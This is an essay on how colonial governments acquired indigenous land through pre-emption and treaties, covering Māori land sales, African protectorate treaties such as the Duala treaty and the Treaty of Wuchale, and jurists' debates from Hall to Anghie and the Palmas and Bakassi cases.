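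Competition also protects sellers who do not know what their land is worth. As Banner explains, they can still get the market price if informed buyers bid against each other. In the early years, many Māori thought they were only granting settlers a right to use the land in certain ways, and they priced it accordingly. With several buyers, someone would have offered more. The Crown had no rivals, so it could keep the whole difference between what the land was worth and what the sellers asked.

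### How settlement lowered what sellers would accept

Suppose that settlers on neighbouring land drive away the deer. The 90 units become half as useful to the people who hunt there, so the least they will accept for each unit also falls by half. Competing settlers would still pay $10 a unit, since they want the land for farming, and the hunters would still receive $900. But a single buyer who bargains parcel by parcel would pay only $247.50 for all 90 units. Even a single buyer who has to pay the same price for every unit could get them all at $5 each. Pre-emption lets a government profit from the damage its own settlers do.

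American settlers did this damage by clearing forest, letting cattle and hogs loose in the woods, and hunting for skins. William Henry Harrison wrote in 1801 that one white hunter destroyed more game than five Indians. Massachusetts already had a closed season for deer in 1694, and in 1718 it banned deer hunting for three years.

American leaders understood that this would lower land prices. In 1783 George Washington wrote that the Indians would retreat as settlement advanced and would be "as ready to sell, as we are to buy". He thought buying the land would be much cheaper than war. Two years later Timothy Pickering, a future secretary of state, saw no need to hurry a purchase, because hunters would put little value on land without game. When Harrison bargained with the Piankeshaw in 1809, he reminded them that little game was left on the land he wanted.

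Kades compares the government to a factory owner whose smoke stunts a neighbour's crops and who then offers to buy the farm. The farmer could sue over the smoke and, if fully compensated, would have no reason to accept a lower price. Native nations had no similar claim for lost game. Epidemics, which the colonists could not control, also weakened these nations' position. The Illinois numbered about 10,500 in 1680 and 2,500 in 1736. By the time they sold land to William Murray in 1773, they could no longer keep neighbouring nations off their territory.

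### Purchase and resale prices

In the early nineteenth century, the United States seldom paid Native nations east of the Mississippi as much as two cents an acre for land, and it charged settlers at least $2 an acre. Kades finds that expenses accounted for little of this difference. In Indiana, the government spent about $90,000 on surveys, salaries and land commissioners up to the War of 1812. The land office at Vincennes took in about that much in its first five months.

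The difference was not all profit, since the government often waited years to sell land and later cut its prices. The Homestead Act of 1862 offered settlers land almost free. But these lower prices mostly changed which Americans benefited from the cheap purchases, shifting gains from the Treasury to settlers.

Banner gives figures for New Zealand, where twelve pence made a shilling and twenty shillings a pound:

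| Land and period | What the government paid | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| All purchases up to 1844 | slightly over £4,000 in total | over £40,000 from land sales |
| 32.6 million acres, mostly in the South Island, 1846–53 | under a halfpenny an acre | |
| Wairarapa, 1853–54 | under 3 pence an acre | |
| Hawke's Bay, 1851–62 | about 6 pence an acre | private buyers paid over 13½ shillings, 1865–73 |
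| Māori land, 1871–84 | about 3 shillings an acre | 53 percent of the private price |
| Māori land, 1890s | about 4 shillings an acre | in some cases 20 percent of private offers |

In Hawke's Bay, private buyers paid more than 25 times as much as the government had. But they bought later, and only about a tenth as much land, so they could choose the best land. Banner grants that prices from different periods are never perfectly comparable, but he finds the gap at least suggestive.

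Comparing government and private prices from the same years gives better evidence. From 1871 the government could shut out rival buyers by announcing that it was negotiating for a piece of land. It then paid about half the private price, and in the 1890s sometimes only a fifth of it. These figures may understate the effect of pre-emption, because the Crown was also selling the millions of acres it had bought cheaply before 1865, which held down what private buyers would offer Māori.

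Banner argues that Māori would have ended the century much poorer even if every buyer had been honest and every seller prudent, because the rules of the market kept land prices low. Historians had usually blamed Māori poverty on Māori wasting the money or the British cheating them, and Banner accepts that both happened. He suspects that the market rules may have done more harm than all the individual misconduct combined, but says that nobody can calculate how much each contributed. The prices support his main argument, since an honest official with no competitors could still pay half the private price.

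### Protection from swindlers

Governments defended pre-emption as a way to protect indigenous sellers, and private buyers had given them good reason to. Claimants said they had bought 9.3 million acres in the early New Zealand purchases, but a commission that investigated found that they had validly bought only 468,000. Many speculators had dealt with people who had no authority to sell. The government's own agents often learned Māori and took more care to find the right owners.

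Fraud also endangered other colonists. A merchant in Philadelphia could cheat a Native nation at little risk to himself, and families on the frontier might die in the reprisals. New York's constitution of 1777 banned private purchases because frauds had caused "dangerous discontents and animosities".

These are reasons to supervise private buyers, but they do not explain why the government should keep the difference in price. A guardian who sold land for a ward would deduct expenses and hand over the rest. By 1844, the New Zealand government had instead taken in about ten times what it had paid for land, and it spent most of the revenue on settlers. Walter Mantell, who bought much of the South Island for the Crown, estimated that he had acquired land worth over £2 million for £5,000 and promises of schools and hospitals.

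The government could have checked each private sale for fraud and still let buyers compete, since its commission was already examining past sales. Kades suggests that the United States could have auctioned land on behalf of Native nations and charged them for its costs. Either arrangement would have cost the government much of its profit. Louis Chamerovzow, a London campaigner for indigenous rights, argued in 1848 that pre-emption was really meant to stop Māori from competing with the Crown in selling land.

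A better defence of the low prices is that settlers created most of the land's value. Francis Fenton, chief judge of the Native Land Court, said in 1876 that New Zealand's land owed its immense value solely to European capital and labour. Similarly, under American law, a government that takes a farm for a public project does not pay the farmer for the value the project will add. But that rule applies to compulsory purchases, and these governments said indigenous owners were free to refuse. An owner who really can refuse usually gets a share of the buyer's expected profit, and Māori in Hawke's Bay got much higher prices once private settlers could bid.

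Many Māori wanted this competition. In the early 1840s the government had little money to buy land, and Māori complained that it would neither buy their land nor let anyone else buy it. In March 1844 Governor Robert FitzRoy allowed settlers to buy directly if they paid a fee of ten shillings an acre, which deterred almost everyone. He cut the fee to a penny in October, and sales surged. His superiors in London disagreed with the policy and recalled him. In 1846 a new law made private purchases a crime.

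In the 1850s Māori opponents of land sales organized to withhold land from the Crown, the single buyer. Many North Island tribes joined the King movement and placed their land under a Māori king who could forbid sales. Agreements not to sell often collapse because the first member to sell can get a high price. Banner argues that pre-emption helped this one last because the Crown would not pay more as land became scarcer, so members had little to gain by selling.

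By 1860 land sales had nearly stopped. The next year Governor Thomas Gore Browne told a Māori assembly that it was illegal to combine to stop others from dealing with their property as they saw fit, although his government allowed Māori to sell land only to the Crown. In 1865 the New Zealand Parliament gave up the Crown's monopoly on buying Māori land and let any one Māori owner bring a tribe's land before the new Native Land Court, which could turn it into titles that settlers could buy.

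## How cession and protectorate treaties transferred Africa

Pre-emption left Māori who wanted to sell land with one lawful buyer. In Africa, European governments and companies used treaties to gain similar control over diplomacy, since a ruler under a protectorate could deal with no foreign power except his protector. Formally, he still governed his own people, unlike a ruler who had ceded his territory. But by about 1910 Europeans governed most of their African protectorates much as they governed colonies, and in many protectorates officials decided who owned the land.

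### From draft to signature

Britain acquired Lagos, a port in what is now Nigeria, by cession. King Docemo at first refused to sign the treaty, but did so on 6 August 1861 with a British warship off the town. In return for a pension, he transferred "absolute dominion and sovereignty" over the port and island, where his people were "still suffered to live". Another article let him keep stamping land transfers to show that no other African had a claim to the land, which suggests that the treaty did not transfer private land. An article added in February 1862 recorded that Docemo had understood the treaty "perfectly".

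A protectorate kept rivals out more cheaply, because the protector did not have to govern. In 1884, as Germany began to claim African territory, the British consul Edward Hewett took a draft treaty to the rulers of the Niger Delta. *Between law and history* (Craven, 2015) summarizes its main articles. Queen Victoria offered the rulers her "gracious favour and protection". They agreed not to correspond or make agreements with other foreign powers, and they let British consuls judge cases involving British subjects. The draft did not mention British sovereignty, and Foreign Office officials were unsure what it gave Britain. One of them, Percy Anderson, noted that the Germans held that their own similar treaties created an exclusive protectorate, and asked, "what view should we say that we take of ours?"

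Trading companies used standard forms on which an agent only had to fill in the date, place, names and territory. Van der Linden quotes two from the Niger. In the first, the National African Company promised not to interfere with local laws, and to take private land only at a price agreed with the owner. Its successor, the Royal Niger Company, governed the area under a royal charter until 1899 and used a tougher form. The rulers ceded "the whole of our territory" for ever, gave the company full jurisdiction and the sole right to mine, and acknowledged receipt of goods whose value the agent wrote in. The company promised to pay landowners "a reasonable amount" for any land it required, but no longer needed their agreement on the price. Van der Linden finds that it hardly ever made these payments.

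Most rulers could not read the European text, so they depended on interpreters. Frederick Lugard, who collected treaties for another British company in East Africa, wrote in his diary that no man would sign the company's treaty form if he understood it. *Writing Sovereignty in Invisible Ink* (Surun 2014) describes treaties that French officials made in 1839 in Casamance, now part of Senegal. The chiefs marked them with crosses, and local dignitaries who could write signed in Arabic. The French calculated the payment in iron bars and then converted it into cloth, gunpowder, guns, brandy and tobacco.

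It was not always clear who had the authority to sign a treaty. In the 1880s Portugal thought it had a protectorate treaty with Dahomey, a powerful kingdom in what is now Benin. The signatories were King Glegle's son and Julião Felix de Souza, a merchant of Brazilian descent who held high office at court. In 1887 Glegle disowned the treaty, de Souza fell from favour, and Portugal gave up its claim. The historian Joseph Djivo, whom Surun cites, suggests that the king may have had others sign so that he could later deny having agreed.

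### What the Berlin Act required

European states also used these treaties as evidence against one another. They agreed on only narrow rules for new claims at the Berlin Conference. The official title of the resulting treaty, given in the University of Oregon's *General Act Of The Conference At Berlin*, mentions rules only for "future occupation on the coast" of Africa.

Article 34 required states to notify the other powers of new protectorates as well as annexations. Article 35 required them to keep enough local authority to protect existing rights and trade, but only in coastal regions they "occupied". A state that assumed a protectorate thus had to give notice but did not have to set up an administration. Other powers had wanted to end the British practice of claiming a district while doing little more there than judging British subjects, and British negotiators fought hard for the exception.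 The foreign secretary, Lord Granville, reasoned that annexation meant assuming sovereignty over territory, while a protectorate recognized the inhabitants' right to their own country and gave the protector only the powers it needed for its duties. If the local ruler was still the government, Britain could hardly have a duty to govern in his place. Granville's argument respected African sovereignty, and it also let Britain keep Germany out of the Niger Delta without paying to run it.

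The rules applied to very little land, since Europeans had already claimed most of the coast and neither article covered the interior. The conference did not divide Africa, although many people still believe it did. Swanepoel (2025), in *Britain and the Association Internationale du Congo, January 1884*, points out that the powers settled many boundaries before the conference and others after it. They did make territorial deals about the mouth of the Congo in Berlin, but outside the formal proceedings. In one, France received the Kouilou valley in return for supporting the claims of King Leopold II of Belgium's private association to the river's north bank.

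No African government took part. The powers did not even invite Zanzibar, which the leading European states recognized as fully sovereign. The American delegate, John Kasson, argued that a state should get the inhabitants' voluntary consent before taking their country, but the Act does not require this.

Historians such as Sybil Crowe have therefore dismissed the Act as nearly empty, while legal scholars such as Anghie treat it as a foundation of colonial rule. Craven thinks it had a large effect, but through its trade rules. The Act banned monopolies and import duties in the Congo basin, which removed the usual ways of paying for a colony. But merchants still needed police, courts and a railway around the rapids, which Leopold's association undertook to provide. The association claimed sovereignty under treaties with more than 450 African chiefs. The powers recognized its claim, and it became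 the Congo Free State.

The new state was soon short of money. Leopold got the other powers to allow a 10 percent import duty, but this was not enough. In 1891 his government declared all "vacant" land state property, along with the ivory and rubber. Traders who bought these from Africans risked a charge of possessing stolen goods. The state also demanded labour instead of taxes and used extreme violence to make people collect rubber. Craven's argument explains well why Leopold first looked for other revenue. It is less convincing for the later years, because the violence continued after the rubber boom had made the Congo very profitable.

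### How protection became government in Nigeria

Many rulers may not have understood what they signed, or may have signed under threat, and jurists disagreed over whether such treaties were legally binding. Van der Linden mostly sets aside consent and asks whether the Europeans kept their written promises. She studied British treaties in Nigeria, French treaties in Equatorial Africa and German treaties in Cameroon, and concluded that the Europeans broke them systematically. They used their control of foreign relations as a starting point for taking over internal government and then the land.

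In Nigeria the early promises were fairly specific. In September 1884 the National African Company told the rulers of Atani that it would respect all their laws and customs, and would not interfere with anyone's existing rights without their consent. Later treaties contained fewer such promises and gave British officials more power. In 1887 the rulers of Obako, on the upper Opobo River, agreed to "act upon" British officials' advice on justice, commerce, the use of resources and anything else that concerned order and good government, which left the rulers little to decide.

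Britain then extended its powers by legislation, without asking the rulers to agree to new terms:

| Year | Measure | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | Foreign Jurisdiction Act | Let the Crown exercise its powers abroad as fully as if it had gained them by cession or conquest |
| 1892 | Order in Council | Treated a protectorate as giving Britain the right to govern its inhabitants |
| 1900 | Native Lands Acquisition Proclamation | Required the High Commissioner's written consent before a non-native could acquire land from Africans in Southern Nigeria |
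| 1903 | Public Lands Act | Let the governor take land for public purposes and limited compensation for unoccupied land |

Under the 1903 law, holders of unoccupied land received no payment unless they could prove at least six months of certain beneficial uses in the previous ten years. Farmers in the region commonly let fields lie fallow to restore the soil, so a family could lose a field without payment because they had left it fallow too long.

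The evidence is strong that Britain took over internal government, but more mixed on whether it took land. In Lagos, officials issued some 4,000 Crown grants between 1868 and 1912 and encouraged individual ownership. As a result, people used land as security for loans, and some families lost it to creditors. But few Europeans settled in southern Nigeria, and most people kept farming under their own rules. Van der Linden notes that even when the government took over the Niger Company's lands in 1916, it left the inhabitants in undisturbed possession.

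### France's unstable terms

French negotiators were often unsure what they were asking for. Surun examined more than 400 treaties between French agents and African rulers and found that legal terms varied from one treaty to the next. In 1838 the naval officer Édouard Bouët made an agreement with the Blackwill brothers, chiefs of Garroway on the coast of present-day Liberia. A French government database lists this agreement as a protectorate. Four years later Bouët had two members of the family sign a treaty on sovereignty over the same place.

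The protectorate became the usual French arrangement only in the last decades of the century. Surun argues that a ruler's consent depended on whether he thought he could divide his sovereignty, giving France the external part and keeping the internal part. If he thought he could not, he might refuse, or he might sign believing he was making an alliance and losing no authority.

Several French treaties in Equatorial Africa combined "protectorate" with "suzerainty", a feudal term for the authority of an overlord. A French naval officer named Cordier signed one of them in March 1883 with the king of Loango, on the coast north of the Congo. Under its third article, the king and his subjects kept their property and remained free to use and sell their land. Treaties further inland often similarly promised that chiefs and people would keep "entire ownership" of their lands.

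In 1899 the French government issued a decree for the French Congo that treated land which was "vacant and without a master" as state property. It gave companies thirty-year concessions over hundreds of thousands of hectares, with a near-monopoly on farming and forest products. The companies often dispossessed the inhabitants. Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, the explorer who had made many of the treaties, spoke out against this exploitation, and France removed him from his post.

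The conflict with the treaties came before a French court at Loango in 1900. British traders claimed land they said they had acquired from its African owners. The French side cited Cordier's treaty of 1883, which had promised the king's subjects that they could sell land. The court nevertheless ruled that the Africans had held only the enjoyment of the land and so could not pass on ownership, and that France held the ultimate title.

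French jurists defended the wider change. Arthur Girault argued that the European presence created new needs and disputes, which forced the protector to intervene and reform local law. Van der Linden points out that Girault in effect admitted that France had not kept its obligations. Girault's argument might justify a court for disputes between Africans and Europeans, but it does not explain why France also needed the land. His colleague Frantz Despagnet was more candid, calling a protectorate a kind of moral conquest that preceded and justified the material one.

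### The Duala treaty

The Duala lived at the mouth of the Wouri River, in what is now Cameroon, and grew rich as middlemen between European ships and the interior. Between 1879 and 1881 their two leading kings, Bell and Akwa, wrote to Queen Victoria offering to come under British authority, but Britain was slow to respond. In July 1884 agents of two Hamburg trading firms, Woermann and Jantzen & Thormählen, offered a treaty instead. According to Bandah Panga's *Legal analysis of German colonisation based on non-compliance with the German-Cameroon pre-treaty*, each king received a voucher for goods worth 1,120 kroo (the local trading currency), or about 22,400 marks.

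On 11 July a British naval captain asked the kings to wait for Hewett. The next day the kings presented written conditions, and the German consul, Emil Schulze, signed them. White traders were to stay at the river and leave trade with the interior to the Duala. The Germans were not to interfere with marriages, levy customs duties or beat people "without fault". The kings also wrote, "Our cultivated ground must not be taken from us".

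The treaty itself, signed the same day, gave the two firms the kings' "rights of sovereignty, the legislation and management" of the country. It contained five reservations:

1. The rights of third persons remained unaffected.
2. Earlier treaties of friendship and commerce with other governments stayed in force.
3. The land the Duala cultivated, and the land their towns stood on, remained the property of "the present owners and their successors".
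4. The firms would go on paying the kings the *coumie*, a yearly trading duty.
5. The Germans would respect local customs during "the first time" of their administration.

The firms passed their rights to the German government, whose commissioner, Gustav Nachtigal, raised the flag on 14 July. Hewett arrived five days later.

Bandah Panga argues that Schulze's signature bound Germany to the earlier conditions as well as to the treaty. He also reads the promise to pay the coumie as preserving the Duala trade monopoly, because paying this duty implied that Europeans would stay on the coast. This is doubtful, since the kings had explicitly asked for the monopoly and the treaty left that wording out. The promise about land appears in both documents, so it does not depend on this argument.

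The traders paid the coumie for the last time in 1887. In 1895 Governor Jesko von Puttkamer barred the Duala from trading in part of the interior. German officials taxed men with several wives. They also flogged people so often that Cameroon became known as "the land of twenty-five", after the standard number of lashes. The Duala sent petitions to the governor and to Berlin. As they lost their trade, many turned to cocoa farming and property, which made their riverside land more important to them.

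In 1910 officials planned to move the Duala inland and turn the riverbank into a European quarter, with an empty strip a kilometre wide between the two populations. They said this would protect Europeans from malaria, but the land had also become valuable. They relied on an imperial decree of 1903 that allowed expropriation for public purposes with compensation. The plan moved people because they were African, and European firms kept their plots in the same part of town. This weakens the argument a government lawyer could make, that the treaty had only made the Duala private owners, who could lose land to a public project as private owners in Germany could.

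Rudolf Duala Manga Bell, grandson of the King Bell who had signed in 1884, led the opposition. He had gone to school in Germany and worked with the colonial government after becoming paramount chief in 1908. In 1912 he and other chiefs cited the treaty in a petition to the Reichstag, the German parliament. The government removed him from office in 1913 and began to clear the Joss Plateau, where the Bell people lived. Manga Bell secretly sent his secretary, Adolf Ngoso Din, to Germany to hire a lawyer and publicize the case.

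This worked for a time. In the spring of 1914 a Reichstag committee delayed the expropriation to get more information. The colonial government then accused Bell of treason for seeking support from other African rulers and from Britain, and the committee let the clearance go ahead. Officials arrested Bell and had Ngoso Din sent back from Germany. A colonial court tried both men on 7 August 1914, days after war broke out in Europe, and the Germans hanged them the next day.

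British and French forces captured the town in September. France, which governed it after the war, did not give the Joss land back. The Duala had protected their land in a written treaty, and thirty years later they had a lawyer, some sympathy in parliament, and leaders who could read the treaty in German. But the government they opposed could pass new decrees and controlled the court that tried Bell.

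### The two texts of the Treaty of Wuchale

Ethiopia also disagreed with its treaty partner about what it had signed. On 2 May 1889 Menelik II, who was about to become emperor, signed the Treaty of Wuchale with the Italian envoy Pietro Antonelli. Menelik wanted arms, a loan and recognition, while Italy wanted land in the north, which became part of its colony of Eritrea. The treaty had official texts in both Amharic and Italian.

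The texts differed in Article 17. The Amharic text allowed Menelik to use the Italian government for his dealings with other powers. In the Italian text, he consented to use it, and Italy took this to mean that he had to, which would make Ethiopia a protectorate. Historians disagree about whether Antonelli made the texts differ deliberately.

In October 1889 Italy notified the other powers of its protectorate, citing Article 34 of the Berlin Act, although that article covered only the coast and most of Ethiopia lay far inland. Most of the powers accepted the claim without asking Menelik. He learned of Italy's interpretation of the treaty when he wrote directly to European rulers and they referred him to Rome. He protested in 1890 that the Amharic text did not require him to deal with other powers through Italy, and in 1893 he renounced the treaty.

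Menelik could fight as well as petition, because he had spent these years buying modern rifles and artillery, some of them from Italy. On 1 March 1896, at Adwa, an Ethiopian army of perhaps 100,000 destroyed an Italian force of fewer than 20,000. In October Italy signed a new treaty that annulled Wuchale and recognized Ethiopia's absolute independence. Italy kept Eritrea and used it as a base to invade Ethiopia again forty years later.

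## Whether treaties with local rulers counted as international law

After Adwa, Italy made peace with Ethiopia as one state with another. Most African rulers lacked an army that could win them this treatment. Many European lawyers taught that international law recognized no sovereignty in these rulers, so they had to explain how such a ruler could have enough authority to sign his country away.

The kings and chiefs of Old Calabar, a group of trading towns near the mouth of the Cross River in what is now Nigeria, signed a version of Hewett's protection treaty on 10 September 1884. In 1913 Britain gave part of their country, the Bakassi peninsula, to Germany. The dispute that followed eventually reached the International Court of Justice (2002). In *Déclaration de M. le juge Rezek*, the Brazilian judge Francisco Rezek asked by "what mysterious divine right" Britain had become the rulers' protector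 if they could not make a treaty. If they could make one, he argued, this treaty had given Britain no power to dispose of their land.

### What European jurists made of the treaties

Some jurists denied that these agreements were treaties. The English jurist William Edward Hall, whose textbook appeared in 1880, called international law a product of "the special civilisation of modern Europe". He held that other countries could come under it only by accepting all of it, with the agreement of the states already under it. In 1883 James Lorimer, a professor at Edinburgh, divided mankind into civilized, barbarous and savage peoples. He gave full political recognition to the first group and partial recognition to states such as Turkey, China and Japan. He recognized the rest only as human beings. Lorimer believed in natural law, so this conclusion was not limited to positivists.

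This view was still held in 1961, when the British jurist Arnold McNair, whom Rezek quotes, wrote that native chiefs and tribes were neither states nor international organizations and so had "no treaty-making capacity". The argument is close to circular. A chief could not make treaties because he did not head a state, and he did not head a state because Europeans had not recognized one. But signing a treaty with him could itself have counted as recognition.

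Westlake took a middle position in 1894. He thought a people could grant any right that it understood and exercised itself. A chief who understood land ownership could therefore transfer land, but not sovereignty in the European sense, which he had never held. In his view, international law settled which European state gained the territory and left the treatment of the inhabitants to that state's conscience.

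Westlake's test depends on what a particular ruler understood, and this varied. Lugard expressed doubts about his company's form in his diary, but in an 1893 article quoted by van der Linden, he described a very different negotiation. He wrote that the king and chiefs knew very well what a written contract was, that they debated every clause "in all its bearings, sometimes for days", and that most of them could write.

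A treaty that was only morally binding could still be a serious commitment. In 1918 the US State Department asked the lawyer Alpheus Snow to collect the law on indigenous peoples. In *The Question of Aborigines in the Law and Practice of Nations*, Snow (1919) compared a treaty with a tribe to an agreement between a guardian and his ward. The guardian could not honourably repudiate the agreement and resume his old powers unless he made another arrangement that was fair to the ward. But unlike a ward, who can usually take a dishonest guardian to court, a tribe had few courts that would hear its complaint against the state that governed it.

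Officials also used the comparison to belittle treaties. Snow reprints an 1830 report in which a committee of the US House of Representatives called Indian treaties "a mode of government, and a substitute for ordinary legislation". On this view, a state could stop making treaties once it was strong enough to legislate instead. The British parliamentary committee that upheld native land rights in 1837 distrusted treaties because, it warned, Europeans would be the cleverer party "in framing, in interpreting, and in evading them".

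European governments showed the treaties to one another. Van der Linden compares them to receipts, which proved to rivals that somebody had already acquired the territory. Citing the Japanese jurist Onuma Yasuaki, she writes that rivals questioned whether the chief had authority over the land, whether the European agent had authority to sign, whether the agreement followed local rules, and whether there had been force or fraud. Hardly any European state argued that an African people was too uncivilized to make a treaty. The lawyer M. F. Lindley, who surveyed state practice in 1926, found that European states had based their claims to inhabited countries on cession or conquest, not on the occupation of ownerless land.

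This practice is strong evidence against Hall, because the powers asked whether local rulers had consented to the treaties. His defenders could reply that the powers had merely agreed to respect each other's signed papers, as gold miners respect each other's stakes, but that would not explain why the powers asked about the rulers' consent.

### Alexandrowicz and Anghie

Charles Henry Alexandrowicz, a Polish-born jurist who taught in Madras in the 1950s, argued that Hall's generation had narrowed an older, more generous law. He compared Europeans' treaties with Asian rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries to the African treaties of the nineteenth. He found that the earlier treaties reflected a law of nations that gave all nations equal dignity and let them make agreements as equals. Grotius had relied on this idea in 1609, when he argued that Portugal could not own the East Indies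 because places such as Java and Ceylon had kings and laws of their own.

Alexandrowicz applied this account to Africa in *Le rôle des Traités dans les relations entre les puissances européennes*, which distinguishes three periods. Until about 1800, Europeans dealt mainly with North African powers and did not discriminate against them. Clauses on equality and reciprocity then disappeared, although African rulers kept some influence over negotiations. After the Berlin Conference, most jurists adopted a new idea of the protectorate, under which the protector could occupy and annex the country. If Alexandrowicz is right, a colonial power cannot excuse itself by saying that international law had always excluded Africans.

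Anghie thinks the exclusion began much earlier, with Vitoria. In his account, jurists worked out what sovereignty was partly by explaining why the peoples they met overseas did not have it. He rejects the usual story that Europeans developed the idea among themselves and later extended it to everyone else. A colonial treaty recognized a ruler's sovereignty just long enough for him to hand it over. Surun compares a treaty read this way to a text in disappearing ink.

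Alexandrowicz relied on the clauses of treaties, while Anghie relied mostly on the books of European jurists. Surun objects that Anghie therefore explains how Europeans tried to deny other peoples' legal capacity better than he explains their actual dealings with those peoples. Her evidence from French treaties in West Africa shows that recognition declined unevenly. In 1836 France acquired "full ownership" of Carabane, an island in what is now Senegal, and paid no royalty to acknowledge the local chief as overlord of the land. Yet when it bought land for a fort at Medina in 1855, it paid the ruler of Khasso a customary due that acknowledged him as overlord.

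Surun's evidence fits the general trend Alexandrowicz described, but not his neat division into periods. It is hard to reconcile with the view that Europeans had denied such rulers any legal standing since the sixteenth century. But Anghie chose the right evidence for explaining later court decisions, because judges relied more on the jurists' doctrines than on how people had bargained in Khasso.

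### The two texts of the Treaty of Waitangi

Britain acknowledged a declaration of independence by northern Māori chiefs in the 1830s. In August 1839 the colonial secretary, Lord Normanby, told Captain William Hobson that Britain recognized New Zealand as a sovereign state, "so far" as this was possible for a people of scattered tribes. He instructed Hobson to obtain sovereignty by consent.

Hobson and his colleagues drafted the treaty in English, and the missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward translated it into Māori overnight. More than 40 chiefs signed the Māori text at Waitangi on 6 February 1840, and about 500 signed elsewhere over the following months. Only 39 signed an English copy.

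| Article | English text | Māori text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chiefs cede "sovereignty" to the Queen | The chiefs give the Queen *kawanatanga*, or government |
| 2 | The Queen guarantees possession of lands, forests, fisheries and other property, and gains pre-emption | The Queen guarantees *tino rangatiratanga*, or full chiefly authority, over lands, villages and everything the people treasure, and may buy land that its owners want to sell |
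| 3 | Māori gain the rights of British subjects | Māori gain the same rights as the people of England |

The argument is mostly about *kawanatanga*. Missionaries formed the word from *kawana*, their Māori spelling of "governor". The declaration of independence had used stronger words for sovereign power, *kingitanga* (kingship) and *mana* (authority). A chief who compared the documents could conclude that he was accepting a governor and keeping his own authority, especially since the second article promised him *rangatiratanga*. In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission that investigates breaches of the treaty, found that the northern chiefs who signed in February 1840 had not ceded sovereignty. In its view, they had agreed to let the governor control the settlers and to share authority with him.

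However, several chiefs at Waitangi spoke against the treaty because a governor would stand above them, which suggests that they expected him to have power over Māori as well. Even on this reading, the Māori text promised the chiefs more than the English one did.

On 21 May 1840, while his agents were still collecting signatures in the South Island, Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over the North Island by cession and over the South Island by discovery.

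### Wi Parata and its later standing

Ngāti Toa, a tribe near Wellington, had given the Church of England land at Whitireia for a school. The Crown granted the land to the bishop in 1850, but the church never built the school. Wiremu Parata, a Ngāti Toa chief, sued to have the grant set aside, saying the Crown had made it without the tribe's knowledge or consent.

Chief Justice James Prendergast dismissed Wi Parata's case in October 1877, in a judgment preserved in Papers Past's *Supreme Court in Banco*. He said that the British had found Māori without any civil government or settled law, so no political body had existed that could cede sovereignty, and as a cession the Treaty of Waitangi was "a simple nullity". On property, he said the treaty only repeated duties that the Crown already had as the "first civilised occupier" of a thinly peopled country. He saw no known legal principles by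 which a court could judge whether the Crown had performed these duties, so the Crown had to be "the sole arbiter of its own justice".

An 1865 statute conflicted with Prendergast's position because it required the courts to decide questions about land held under Māori custom. He answered that a phrase in a statute "cannot call what is non-existent into being". He also held that the statute did not bind the Crown.

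Having found Māori too disorganized to have made a treaty, he then treated them as if they had made one. In their dealings with the Crown over land, he wrote, they were "exactly on the footing of foreigners secured by treaty stipulations". That made these dealings acts of state, which courts do not review, so Māori had no case.

Morris argues in *James Prendergast and the Treaty of Waitangi* that critics have demonized Prendergast and should read him as a man of his time. Prendergast did rely on respected authorities, including Marshall's opinion in *Johnson*, and he said that the case did not directly concern sovereignty. But he also had a local precedent with a different emphasis, an 1847 decision in which judges of the same court said that the Crown must respect native title and, in peacetime, could extinguish it only with the owners' free consent. Prendergast cited that decision and rejected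 one judge's suggestion that a native owner could challenge a Crown grant.

His ruling influenced how governments handled the treaty for decades, according to NZHistory's *The Chief Justice declares that the Treaty of Waitangi is worthless*. The Privy Council rejected its approach to native title in 1901. When the Privy Council criticized the New Zealand courts again in 1903, the judges protested in public because they thought its view threatened settlers' titles. As late as 1963, New Zealand's Court of Appeal followed Prendergast's reasoning in a case about the foreshore, the land between high and low tide. In 2003 it held instead that Britain's acquisition of sovereignty had not by itself ended Māori customary property, even in the foreshore and seabed. The next year Parliament passed a law giving the Crown most of this land, and it replaced that law in 2011.

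Courts still cannot enforce the Treaty of Waitangi directly in most cases. In 1941 the Privy Council held that courts could enforce treaty rights only if a statute had adopted them. Since 1975 New Zealand's Parliament has referred to the "principles" of the treaty in many statutes, and judges and the Waitangi Tribunal have worked out what these are.

In November 2024, ACT, a small party in New Zealand's governing coalition, introduced a Treaty Principles Bill to define the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi by statute. Under the bill, the government would have had full power to govern and Parliament full power to make laws. Māori groups would have had different rights from everyone else only where a settlement of treaty claims included those rights. ACT argued that Parliament should decide what the principles meant and that everyone should have the same rights. Opponents replied that one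 party to the treaty was rewriting it without the other. About 42,000 people marched to Parliament in protest, and on 10 April 2025 Parliament rejected the bill by 112 votes to 11.

The coalition continued to narrow Māori claims. In October 2025 Parliament tightened the test for customary title to the foreshore and seabed, overriding how courts had applied the 2011 law. The coalition partners had also agreed to review references to the treaty principles in other statutes.

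### Island of Palmas

In the Palmas case, a colonial power used agreements with local rulers against another colonial power. The United States believed it had acquired the island of Palmas with the Philippines, but when an American general, Leonard Wood, visited in 1906, he found a Dutch flag there. The Netherlands based its claim partly on contracts with the rulers of the nearby Sangi islands, the earliest from 1677.

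In the *Island of Palmas case*, Huber (1928) ruled that contracts with local rulers were not treaties that could create rights and duties in international law, but were "facts of which that law must in certain circumstances take account". He called them "a form of internal organisation of a colonial territory", based on local self-government. The ruler's signature therefore helped the Dutch defeat the American claim to the island but gave the ruler no claim against the Dutch.

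The contracts are a problem for Alexandrowicz's argument too. According to Huber, they made the ruler a vassal of the Dutch East India Company and restricted his dealings with other foreigners. So some Europeans were making very unequal agreements in Asia long before the nineteenth century.

Huber also had to decide whether Spain's discovery of the island had given it a title to pass on to the United States. He answered with what lawyers call the intertemporal rule, which has two parts:

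1. A court must judge an act by the law in force when it was done, and not by the law in force when the dispute arises.
2. A right that was valid when someone acquired it lasts only if the holder keeps meeting the conditions that later law requires.

Suppose Spain gained title to Palmas in the sixteenth century merely by sighting it. Under the first part of the rule, a modern judge could not reject that title on the ground that sighting an island should count for nothing. But by the nineteenth century, a state had to exercise authority over territory to keep it. The Dutch had done so on Palmas and Spain had not, so Spain no longer had a title to transfer.

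### Old Calabar and Bakassi

Bakassi became part of German Cameroon in 1913, passed to British administration after the First World War, and went to independent Cameroon after a plebiscite in 1961. Many of its people were Nigerians. In *Cameroon v Nigeria*, Nigeria argued that the rulers of Old Calabar had kept their sovereignty in 1884, so Britain had no right to give Bakassi to Germany. Cameroon replied that protectorates of this kind had differed little from colonies in international law.

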